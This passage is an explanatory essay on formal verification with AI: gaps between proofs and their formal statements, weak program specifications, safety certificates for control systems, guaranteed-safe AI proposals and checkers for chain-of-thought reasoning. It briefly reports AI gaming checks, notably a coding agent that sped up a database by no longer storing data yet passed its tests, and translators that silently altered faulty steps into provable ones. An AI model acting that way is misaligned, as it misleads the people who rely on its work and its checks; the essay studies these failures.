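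Many experts had instead wanted to know whether a fluid's own motion can make the equations blow up, so they usually study them without an outside force. "The most important problem is unsolved", Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the method that OpenAI used, replies that all known fluids are under some outside force, so it makes sense to include one. But this force is highly contrived. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears without the force, so the method cannot be extended to the version most experts care about.

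Both of Fefferman's options could be true, so proving one need not settle the other. Solutions to the equations may always stay smooth without a force and still blow up under a specially designed one. Checking the Lean statement could not have exposed this gap, because it was already in the official problem.

Checking the Lean code does not check the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found that they don't match. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction and F is a function of two periodic variables. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5.

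The Lean proof needs an extra derivative because it adds up waves differently. Any such F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k made of two whole numbers. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the size of each wave is at most a constant times 1/|k|^(m+4). Solving the equation can multiply the wave by |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³. About r frequencies lie near distance r from zero, so the total is roughly 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which is finite. The Lean proof adds up terms of size 1/|k|⁴ instead, which takes one more derivative, so the bound it checks is weaker than the paper's.

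The paper and the Lean version differ more in a later estimate of the pressure. The paper's bound depends on the local size of a velocity difference, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and the two proofs use different inequalities. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each discrepancy in under four minutes.

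Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong. But anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper can't cite the Lean proof as evidence for it and must check the written argument instead. The main theorem doesn't depend on that argument, since the Lean proof establishes the theorem in a different way.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate all of mathematics faithfully, and that the task is harder than deciding whether a given program ever stops. Their example is an imaginary textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. For some number e, its author defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p_e(n, x₁, ..., x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, ..., x_k. The author then sets r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1.

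The algebra is trivial, but n_e might not exist. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If n_e does not exist, neither does r_e, and the remark has no faithful translation. A good translator should decline to translate it.
2. A translator that always gives the right response, either a faithful translation or a refusal, therefore reveals for every e whether n_e exists.
3. If there are at least nine unknowns, the polynomials can imitate any program. For every program there is an e such that the equation for n has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. So n_e exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.
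4. No algorithm can decide this for every program, even with the help of an oracle that answers any question about whether a program stops on a particular input.

Suppose we ask the oracle about the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the program runs forever on some input, we will eventually find it, but if it stops on every input, we will never finish asking, so this method can't confirm that it does. The full proof shows that no cleverer use of the oracle works either. More complicated definitions of n_e make the problem harder without limit.

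The mathematics in steps 3 and 4 is standard, so the argument depends mostly on step 1. A translator could write "there is a smallest such n, and the equation holds for r = 1/(n + 1)". This is a well-formed statement for every e, and the translator can write it without knowing whether it is true, as with any conjecture. The translation follows Bertrand Russell's 1905 analysis of phrases like "the smallest n", on which the remark is false if n_e does not exist but still has a meaning to translate. Bastounis and colleagues could object that the textbook's author takes the existence of n_e for granted and doesn't assert it. Even so, making a hidden assumption explicit seems to be good translation, and deciding whether the assumption holds is then up to the solver.

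If step 1 is right, no translator can respond correctly in every possible case. That doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", limit how well a translator can do on the mathematics people actually write, or prevent a person from checking a single statement. For example, the paper uses the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n. A reader can see in a minute that n_e does not exist for this polynomial, because it equals zero for every n when x₁ = n and x₂ = 0.

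Lean will accept a translation of this example anyway. Its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so n_e becomes 0, r_e becomes 1, and the algebra still works. A system that keeps guessing until Lean accepts something can easily end up with this translation. This danger comes from a convention that readers of Lean can learn to look for, not from undecidability.

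### Tests for a formal statement

One way to test a translation is to derive consequences from it. If Fermat's Last Theorem is stated over numbers that include 0, it implies that 0³ + 0³ differs from 0³, which is false. Mohammad and Sheikh automate this test by having a model write statements that should follow from the original sentence and others that should imply it. Their method then uses Lean to attempt to prove the same implications for the translation. Testing only what follows from the translation would miss one that is too strong, because it implies everything the original does. On translations with errors introduced by fixed rules, the method found 89.6 percent of the errors while raising false alarms on 3 percent of the faithful translations. A language model acting as a judge found 63.3 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Natural errors may be harder to find than these artificial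 ones. The method also misses differences in convention that don't affect the implications, and if the model has misunderstood the question, its test statements will contain the same misunderstanding.

Trying to disprove a formal statement can catch a translation that is false by accident. One of the statements in the study by Zhang and colleagues is that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10. A solver that tried to disprove it could have found the counterexample quickly.

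This test can't detect a translation that is true but too weak, like the swapped version of the theorem on maxima. Checking for a suspiciously easy proof can help. If a model proves a famous conjecture in one line, for example, somebody should reread the formal statement. But a weakened statement that is still hard to prove passes both tests.

Another check is to compare two independent translations. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* describes BEq, a method that tries to prove that two formal statements imply each other. Zhang and colleagues used an adapted version on 183 pairs of accepted translations and certified 113 as equivalent. The other 70 remained unresolved, since two statements can be equivalent even if no proof is found. Zhang and colleagues also required each proof to use the statement it started from, because otherwise any two theorems would pass. Equivalent translations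 can still both be wrong if they contain the same mistake. For example, two translations of Fermat's Last Theorem that both allow the variables to be 0 are equivalent, but both are false.

Someone who can't read Lean can ask a model to translate the statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original question. In Mohammad and Sheikh's test, this found 58.9 percent of the errors at the same false-alarm rate. A model that recognizes a well-known theorem may describe that theorem instead of what the code states. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation back must also be faithful, which raises the original problem again. Reading the Lean code directly avoids this, but expert readers don't always agree. When Zhang and colleagues had three people review 59 translations by another system, each pair of reviewers agreed on between 76 and 91 percent of them.

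## Certificates for programs and physical systems

When a solver's answer is a program, the formal statement to check is a specification, which states what the program must do. It usually consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input that satisfies the precondition. A physical system can also have a specification, for example that a robot never enters a certain area. Specifications can be unfaithful in the same ways as other formal statements, and there is often less to compare them with, because few programmers write down exactly what their program should do, while most theorems have a precise version in a textbook or paper.

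### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. This Lean program meets the specification:

```
def badSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The routine ignores its input and returns the empty list. According to the theorem, no number in the output is larger than a later one, which is true because the output contains no numbers.

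The programmer could add that every number in the output must occur in the input, but the empty list also passes that test. Requiring every number in the input to occur in the output rules out the empty list, but still lets the routine turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The right condition is that each number occurs equally often in both lists. Together with the ordering, this determines the output. The two conditions still don't limit the running time, so a routine could try every arrangement until it found the right one, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements.

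*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. The verifier accepts the program even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Tests can leave the same kind of gap. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests.

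### Models that write code and proofs

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 problems from two programming-contest websites. Each comes with an English description, an expert-reviewed specification, a working program in Rust, and a proof accepted by Verus, a verifier for Rust. The best of ten models, GPT-5.5, wrote a correct program for 97.5 percent of the problems, but a good specification for only 57.2 percent and a proof for 13.8 percent. It completed the whole task, from the description to a verified program, for 6.8 percent.

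To find weak specifications, the researchers ran the postconditions on deliberately wrong outputs, typically about 2,600 per problem. They found 60 faulty postconditions in their own reference set. One belonged to a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 for both if the number is absent, but the postcondition also accepted −9 and −8.

Coding agents have done much better on other benchmarks. *SeVerus* (2026) cites a set of 849 proof tasks from eight open-source Rust projects, of which the best agent solved more than 80 percent. But these tasks come from finished projects, whereas someone verifying new software may first have to invent the helper lemmas.

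Faults in a benchmark can also hide what agents can do. CLEVER has 161 small programming problems in Lean, and the best systems in its original evaluation completed only one. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tried newer agents, the best of which completed 59. They found arguable errors in 80 of the reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. On the problems whose supplied material was sound, the best agent succeeded 96.2 percent of the time. CLEVER also requires a proof that the agent's specification is equivalent to the reference, so an agent can fail by choosing a different but reasonable reading of an ambiguous description.

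A high acceptance rate can mean little if nobody checks the specifications. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system for generating verified code. On 164 short Python tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but only 5.3 percent of the accepted ones had any postcondition. For the rest, it had established properties such as termination, but nothing general about the output. The researchers' own system requires each component of a program to have at least one postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 14.8 percent of its verified programs for VeriContest's LeetCode problems failed hidden tests.

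### Repairing real software

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides specifications and proofs for 500 real issues in Python projects on GitHub. In one issue, a plotting library cuts off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plotted area and each side of the area to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a tiny histogram in the corner of an enormous plot would pass. The proof assumes that an existing function returns all the points in order. The researchers tested such assumptions on many inputs but did not prove them.

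Claude Opus 4.8, working without a specification, resolved 425 of the 500 issues according to hidden tests. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which the model's repair failed and the human repair worked, and they found such inputs for 134 of the 425 repairs. Some of these differences may not matter to users, but the tests had clearly missed many failures.

Given a correct specification and a verifier, the model resolved about 95 percent of the issues. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the supplied specifications, because the agent that wrote them had seen the human repair and the hidden tests. But only 56 percent of the specifications that the model wrote from the issue alone passed an audit. Most of those that failed described some functions correctly but left out others that the repair also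 had to get right.

Some properties are desirable in almost any program, so they don't need a new specification each time. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). They establish that the code exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to 239 entry points, with inputs under 64 megabytes, running on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). This is valuable for security because attackers often exploit memory errors.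 But the proofs don't show that a library does its job, since a faulty program like badSort can also run without crashing.

### lean-zip

In a project led by Kim Morrison, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data shorter than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. This would also be true of two functions that leave the data unchanged, but lean-zip's other proofs cover parts of the compression method itself.

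kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent then ran more than 105 million automated tests in about 19 hours. It found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered.

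One bug was in the code that opens archive files, which no theorem covered. A 156-byte file could be marked as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. A specification could have ruled this out by requiring the program to return either the data or an error message for every possible file.

The other was the memory fault in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every running Lean program. The fault had been in every version of Lean up to then. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit computer starts again from 0 when a sum reaches 2^64, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more data than they could hold. More theorems about lean-zip would not have helped, because the runtime is part of the trusted base.

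### A wrong number in a cryptographic specification

In February 2026 the security company Symbolic Software published *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which criticizes the claims made for Cryspen's partly verified cryptographic library, libcrux. Symbolic Software sells security services and is in an open dispute with Cryspen, which had blocked its GitHub account. These are reasons for caution about how it describes Cryspen's conduct, but anyone can recalculate the main example.

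One step in the encryption standard ML-KEM multiplies a number y by 3,329, divides the result by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round a division by N this way, a program can add N/2 before dividing and then round down. The specification in libcrux always added 1,664, which is right for a division by 3,329 but not for one by 2^d. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 1,664/2 = 832, while the standard gives 0.

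The program did this step correctly, so any proof that it matched the specification should have failed. The mismatch went unnoticed for a year and a half because the build settings made the verifier accept the proof without checking it.

In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) found a more dangerous error in a verified implementation of a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. A flaw in the soundness proof had hidden an attack that could make an honest checker accept false statements. Pereira had also co-written the paper that presented the implementation.

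### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A specification for a moving machine often covers every future moment. Engineers describe the machine by its state, such as its position and speed, and by equations for how fast the state changes. They usually can't solve these equations for every possible starting point, but they may find a function of the state that makes solving them unnecessary.

A Lyapunov function certifies that a system settles at a rest point. The function is zero at that point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves. For a system with x′ = −x, where x′ is the rate at which x changes, the function V = x² changes at the rate 2x · x′ = −2x², which is negative unless x is 0. If we knew only that V never increased, it would certify that the system stays near its rest point, but not that it returns there.

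A barrier function certifies that a system never enters an unsafe region. The function is zero or positive wherever the system may start, negative throughout the unsafe region, and increasing as the system moves wherever the function equals zero.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use a language model to propose such functions and then try to verify them. One of their examples has a state (x₁, x₂) and two controls, u₀ and u₁:

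- x₁′ = x₂ + u₀
- x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The system starts at most 0.6 from the origin and must never come within a distance of 1 of the point (2, 2). The model proposed the controls u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), with the barrier function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂². W is positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. The certificate is valid if four conditions hold:

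1. Both controls stay between −1 and 1, the limits of the machine. In fact x/(1 + x²) always lies between −1/2 and 1/2.
2. W is not negative in the starting region. It is at least 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 there.
3. W is negative throughout the unsafe region. The nearest unsafe point is about 1.83 from the origin, so W is at most about −2.3.
4. W increases wherever it equals zero, which means everywhere on the circle.

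The method first tries SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of conditions. A solver proves a condition by showing that no values violate it. The solver cvc5 proved the limits on the controls, and Z3 proved the conditions on the starting and unsafe regions. The condition on the circle was harder because it contains a cosine, which Z3 doesn't support. A third solver, dReal, handles cosines but needs limits on the variables, and here the state could be anywhere in the plane. After cvc5 timed out at 30 seconds, an AI agent wrote a proof in Lean, and its third attempt passed Lean's check.

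The argument is short enough to follow by hand. W changes at the rate −2x₁x₁′ − 2x₂x₂′. Substituting the equations and the controls gives

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1. Both denominators are at most 2, so the two fractions add up to at least x₁² + x₂², which is 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and the bracket before it lies between −7/5 and −6/5, so their product is at least −7/10. The cosine term is never negative. W therefore increases at a rate of at least 3/10.

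The system starts inside the circle and moves continuously, so it would have to cross the circle to reach the unsafe region. At the moment it crossed, W would be zero and about to become negative. But W is increasing at every point of the circle, so the system can't cross it. This holds for all time and every permitted starting point, and proving it requires no simulation.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems, including 66 of the 80 that came from earlier research. It verified 57 with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. The remaining 24 systems are not necessarily unsafe, because the model may have failed to find a suitable function or proof. LLM2Cert also verified 40 of the 51 systems that five older methods could handle. Together, the older methods had verified 19 of them, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions. Some of these methods ignore a small area around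 the rest point or tolerate small numerical errors.

### The equations and the machine

The certificate proves a statement about the equations. It applies to a real machine only if the machine obeys them, and checking the proof again can't confirm that. A worn motor, a faulty sensor, or a computer that adjusts the controls too slowly could make the machine behave differently.

In this example, we can calculate how wrong the equations may be. Suppose the state's true rate of change differs from the one in the equations by a vector of length e. On the circle, this can reduce the rate at which W increases by at most 2e. Since the equations give a rate of at least 0.3, W still increases as long as e is less than 0.15. An engineer could include this margin in the theorem and prove that the system is safe despite any disturbance smaller than 0.15. That would be a better certificate, but it would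 still assume that all disturbances on the real machine stay below 0.15. Measurements can support this assumption, but they can't rule out a larger disturbance in the future, such as a strong gust of wind.

### Guaranteed safety for AI systems

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying this approach to AI systems in general. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. In the example above, the equations are the world model and the specification is to stay away from (2, 2).

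Andrew Dickson objects that no physical machine has a guarantee this strong today. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, but only against faults in the software itself. He cites an analysis in which such faults account for about 20 percent of the risk to Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

He expects the gravest dangers from AI to be much harder to model than a landing. In his view, predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Modellers would also need detailed measurements of the body they were simulating. Even with a finished proof, a buyer would have to establish that their machine is the one described in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. Someone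 who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it at all.

Defenders of the proposal reply that Dickson attacks a much more ambitious version of it. Dalrymple and colleagues give narrower examples, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that can't produce certain pathogens. A synthesizer could compare every order with a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that it refuses them doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a good answer to the objection about simulation, but it limits the guarantee to the sequences on the list. Biologists would still have to judge whether the list includes every dangerous one. Dickson's point about inspecting the machine also applies to the synthesizer.

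A probabilistic guarantee also depends on its world model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The total chance of harm could then be slightly more than 1 percent. Better evidence for the model could reduce this figure far more than a stronger proof would.

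The results of 2026 mostly fit Dickson's expectation that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. Claude can produce 180 million lines of proof about compiled code, but when Ma and colleagues asked it to specify a repair, it often left out part of what the repair had to do. LLM2Cert started from equations that people had already written.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) continues to fund research on guaranteed safety with public money through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the teams, whose fields include formal verification and category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. As of 2026, proofs and certificates cover code on a modelled processor and systems with known equations. A guarantee for an AI model that talks to people or acts among them would need a world model that includes those people, and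 nobody has one precise enough to support a proof.

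## Expert reasoning written as steps that can be checked one by one

Tax advisers, doctors and biologists mostly argue in prose, with no theorem to formalize and no system of equations to start from. A reader can easily miss one bad step in several pages of sensible reasoning. Researchers have tried two ways of turning such arguments into proof witnesses. Some translate every step into logic, so that a program can test whether it follows from the earlier ones. Others keep the steps in ordinary language but require a justification for everything each step changes, and have AI models judge the justifications.

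### From prose to formulas

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, check a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. In their main example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. He was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the rules grant the benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent. The model reasons in four steps:

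1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Charlie therefore qualifies in 2023.

VeriCoT checks the steps in order. A language model writes each step as a logical formula, and Z3, one of the SMT solvers used in LLM2Cert, compares the formula with everything established so far. If the formula follows, the step passes. If it conflicts, the step is labelled "contradiction". If it does neither, a language model looks for premises in the question, the source document and common sense that would make the formula follow, and Z3 tests the step again. A step that still doesn't follow is labelled "ungrounded", and a step that the model can't express as a formula after several attempts is labelled "untranslatable". The argument passes only if every step does.

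Here the first step comes directly from the question. The second needs a commonsense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The third follows from the rule in the document, because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. The fourth step needs no new premise.

Suppose the second step had been that Charlie is at most 15. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction, but by their definitions the step is ungrounded. The premise only limits his age to at most 18, and an age of 14 would satisfy both claims. A contradiction would also require a premise that sets a minimum age above 15. The two verdicts call for different responses because an ungrounded step may be true but lack support.

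A correct answer can fail VeriCoT's check because of an unnecessary remark in the reasoning. In one logic puzzle, the model correctly concluded that a mouse visits a rabbit, but added that no animal eats another except the mouse, which eats a tiger. Nothing in the puzzle supports this, so the step was ungrounded. In a tax question, VeriCoT could not translate the comment that "there might be jurisdictional implications", because its logic cannot express possibility. After receiving this verdict, the model deleted the comment and its answer passed.

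Two numbers describe a system that either certifies an answer or declines to. Coverage is the share of attempted questions on which it certifies an answer, and certified precision is the share of certified answers that are right. VeriCoT had these results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024:

| Questions | Coverage | Certified precision | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
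| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check is strong evidence that an answer to a logic puzzle is right. It is much weaker evidence in biomedicine, where only about 86 answers passed and a difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

When the researchers turned off the search for premises, coverage fell to 3.3 percent on the puzzles, 2.9 percent in biomedicine and 0.6 percent in tax law. Almost every argument that passes therefore depends on premises that a language model supplied. Z3 would accept a false premise, such as that the sky is purple, if it closed a gap and contradicted nothing. A second language model can screen the premises, and it judged 84 percent of the commonsense premises in the tax questions acceptable. If an argument needed three such premises and their faults were independent,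 all three would be acceptable only 59 percent of the time. But VeriCoT lists the premises, so a tax adviser can read them without reconstructing the argument.

### When translation helps

Translating a problem into logic can make a model's answers better or much worse. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) had five models from early 2025 answer questions directly and also translate them for the solver Z3. On the ProofWriter puzzles, translation helped Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite most, raising its accuracy from 41 percent, the lowest of the five when answering directly, to 75 percent. It lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek R1 from 94 to 49 percent. On FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems in more varied language, all five models did worse with translation, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 94.5 to 50 percent. The paper's abstract attributes this fall to "factual"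 tasks, although FOLIO tests logic.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words did little to show which translations were wrong. Ganguly and colleagues also generated many translations of the same problem and measured how much their structure varied. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, a wrong translation scored as more uncertain than a right one in 93 percent of comparisons, though o3-mini made few errors there to detect. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the same puzzles, the figure was 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

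One bad clause can make the translation of a whole problem fail, whereas translating step by step limits the damage to one step. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) compared the two methods using five newer models. On FOLIO, the models averaged 80.9 percent when they reasoned in prose, 77.5 percent when they translated the whole problem, and 88.4 percent with step-by-step checks. On ProofWriter, the averages were 87.0, 97.2 and 96.8 percent, in the same order, so translating the whole problem works well when the language is simple enough.

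The step-by-step system does not certify its answers. It uses the proved steps only when the model has answered "uncertain", to check whether the claim or its negation can now be proved. These rechecks improved 326 answers and worsened 19. If the model answers "true" or "false", the system keeps that answer even if none of the steps passed.

### Translators that correct mistakes

Checking reasoning is most useful when a step is wrong, so a translator that quietly corrects the step defeats the purpose. ChatGPT-6 did this with the faulty factorization that Bastounis and his co-authors gave it. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct, and had GPT-5.2 plant a subtle error in each. Eight AI translators then turned both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to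 prove or refute each translation. If the prover can prove the translation of a false step, the translator has changed the meaning.

The translators did this in several ways:

- One step claimed that 2 × 54 = 118. StepFun's translator wrote 108.
- Another gave the length of a line as 12 units when it should have been 13. GPT-5.2 left out the line and wrote 12 = 12.
- A third assumed that 3^x = 5 and concluded that 3^(x+2) = 51, although the correct value is 45. A translator called Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption.
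- A fourth calculated a customer's change by adding the price to the amount paid. Claude Opus 4.7 made this equation an assumption and then concluded the same equation.

All four translators trained specifically for Lean often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the one that handled correct steps best, also corrected the most errors on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training on correct Lean proofs teaches a translator to produce provable statements regardless of the input. The four general-purpose models altered fewer errors, but they had instructions to keep any mistake exactly as written, which may explain part of the difference.

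These counts are lower limits because the prover could not settle every statement, and because a translation that is false, as it should be, can still differ in meaning from the original step.

### Licensing every change

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, leave the reasoning in ordinary language. A model called the formalizer rewrites the solver's answer as a series of states. Each state is a list of statements established so far, with a slot for the answer that begins as "ANSWER = ?". Every step leads from one state to the next and carries one of three kinds of justification:

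- **Citation:** a theorem, definition or law that exists and applies here.
- **Computation:** arithmetic, algebra or another mechanical operation.
- **Problem given:** a fact that the question states directly. Anything that merely follows from the question needs its own step.

The justification must license every difference between the two states. It isn't enough for the new statement to be true.

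Suppose the question is which real numbers satisfy x² = 3x, and the solver divides both sides by x and answers 3. Dividing by x is allowed only if x is not 0. If the formalizer adds "x ≠ 0" to the state, it has to justify the addition. The question doesn't state it, and no theorem or calculation can supply it, because 0 is in fact a solution. The step fails, and the failure points to the root that the solver lost. A record like this one should pass:

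| Step | New statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² − 3x = 0 | Computation: subtract 3x from both sides |
| 2 | x(x − 3) = 0 | Computation: factor the left side |
| 3 | x = 0 or x = 3 | Citation: a product of real numbers is 0 only if one of them is 0 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 both satisfy x² = 3x | Computation: 0 = 0 and 9 = 9 |
| 5 | ANSWER = 0 and 3 | Citation: definition of a solution |

If the question had asked only for positive solutions, the division would have been fine. The record could import x > 0 from the question, derive x ≠ 0, and then divide.

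In the faulty solution, x ≠ 0 is a hidden premise, a claim that a step needs but that neither the earlier state nor the justification supplies. Saldivar and Slivinski argue that a correct judge will always catch such a premise, because either it appears in the new state as an unlicensed change, or it is missing and the record is incomplete. They are right, but the second case is harder to spot. If the formalizer goes straight from x² = 3x to x = 3, 0 is not mentioned in the record, and the judge has to remember the rule about division, just as a reader of the original prose would. The format helps because it instructs the formalizer to write premises down and lets the judge concentrate on one step.

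All the judges are language models. Separate judges check citations, computations and facts from the question, and another compares the first state with the question. Their instructions warn them that models make things up and tell them to look for errors.

Judges this suspicious also object to good steps. If a judge wrongly rejected 5 percent of good steps, a sound 16-step argument would pass without objection only 44 percent of the time. Theoria therefore has a "pedantry filter", a model that overrides a rejection if every objection is cosmetic. In a 16-step record of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, a judge objected when the label "Assumption H (for contradiction)" became "Assumption H", and the filter overruled it. Theoria can also fix a step by adding a standard convention of the field as an explicit premise. If objections remain after a limited number of repairs,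 it declines to certify the answer.

### Tests on expert questions

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on a cleaned-up part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts. They chose 200 questions at random, but the runs on 15 of them crashed or triggered content filters. Theoria certified answers to 105 of the remaining 185 questions (56.8 percent), and 96 of those answers (91.4 percent) matched the answer key. The solver alone, which could search the web, was right on 83.8 percent of the 185 questions, including 58 of the 80 that Theoria declined to certify, so a refusal is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

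The paper also reports a precision of 100 percent, counting answers that disagree with the answer key as right if the graders found the disagreement defensible. But a panel of four AI models that reviewed the nine disputed answers favoured Theoria in two cases and the key in one, and reached no consistent verdict on the other six, so the figure of 91.4 percent is safer.

A much simpler method selected answers equally well. Claude Opus and a GPT-5.5 model each read whole answers and gave them a confidence score. Of the 105 answers each model scored highest, 97 were right for Opus and 98 for GPT-5.5. When the researchers told Opus to accept an answer only if it was highly confident, it accepted 148, of which 134 were right. Saldivar and Slivinski stress that this let through 14 wrong answers, compared with Theoria's 9. But Opus also accepted 38 more right answers than Theoria at nearly the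 same precision, which many users would prefer.

The methods make different mistakes. At equal coverage, Theoria and Opus between them accepted 14 wrong answers, but both accepted only 2 of these. Requiring both methods to accept an answer left 77 answers, of which 74 were right.

Theoria's clearest advantage came in a test with planted errors. A model generated 95 faulty proofs in 15 fields, each with one error. GPT-5.5 then judged them either step by step in Theoria's format or as a whole:

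| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by Theoria | Caught by whole-proof judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

Nine of the eleven additional catches were hidden premises. The researchers had predicted that the format would help with hidden premises and fabricated citations and make little difference to arithmetic or misapplied theorems. The results fit this prediction, but the whole-proof judge already caught at least 90 percent of everything except hidden premises, which left little room for improvement on other errors. Theoria also made a separate call to the model for each step, while the whole-proof judge made one call per proof, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

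The format suits some subjects better than others. On 65 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, Theoria certified 34 answers, of which 33 were right. It certified all 7 in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, where the solver has to plan a synthesis over several reactions.

### Smaller models and a simple vote

In November 2026, both of Theoria's creators and two other researchers published a study with less favorable results, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026). They ran Theoria with small open-weight models, which anyone can download. In their strongest configuration, they gave it 100 GPQA questions three times each. It certified an answer in 105 of the 300 attempts (35 percent coverage), and 92 of those answers were right (87.6 percent certified precision). The solver's first answers had been right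 only 56.3 percent of the time.

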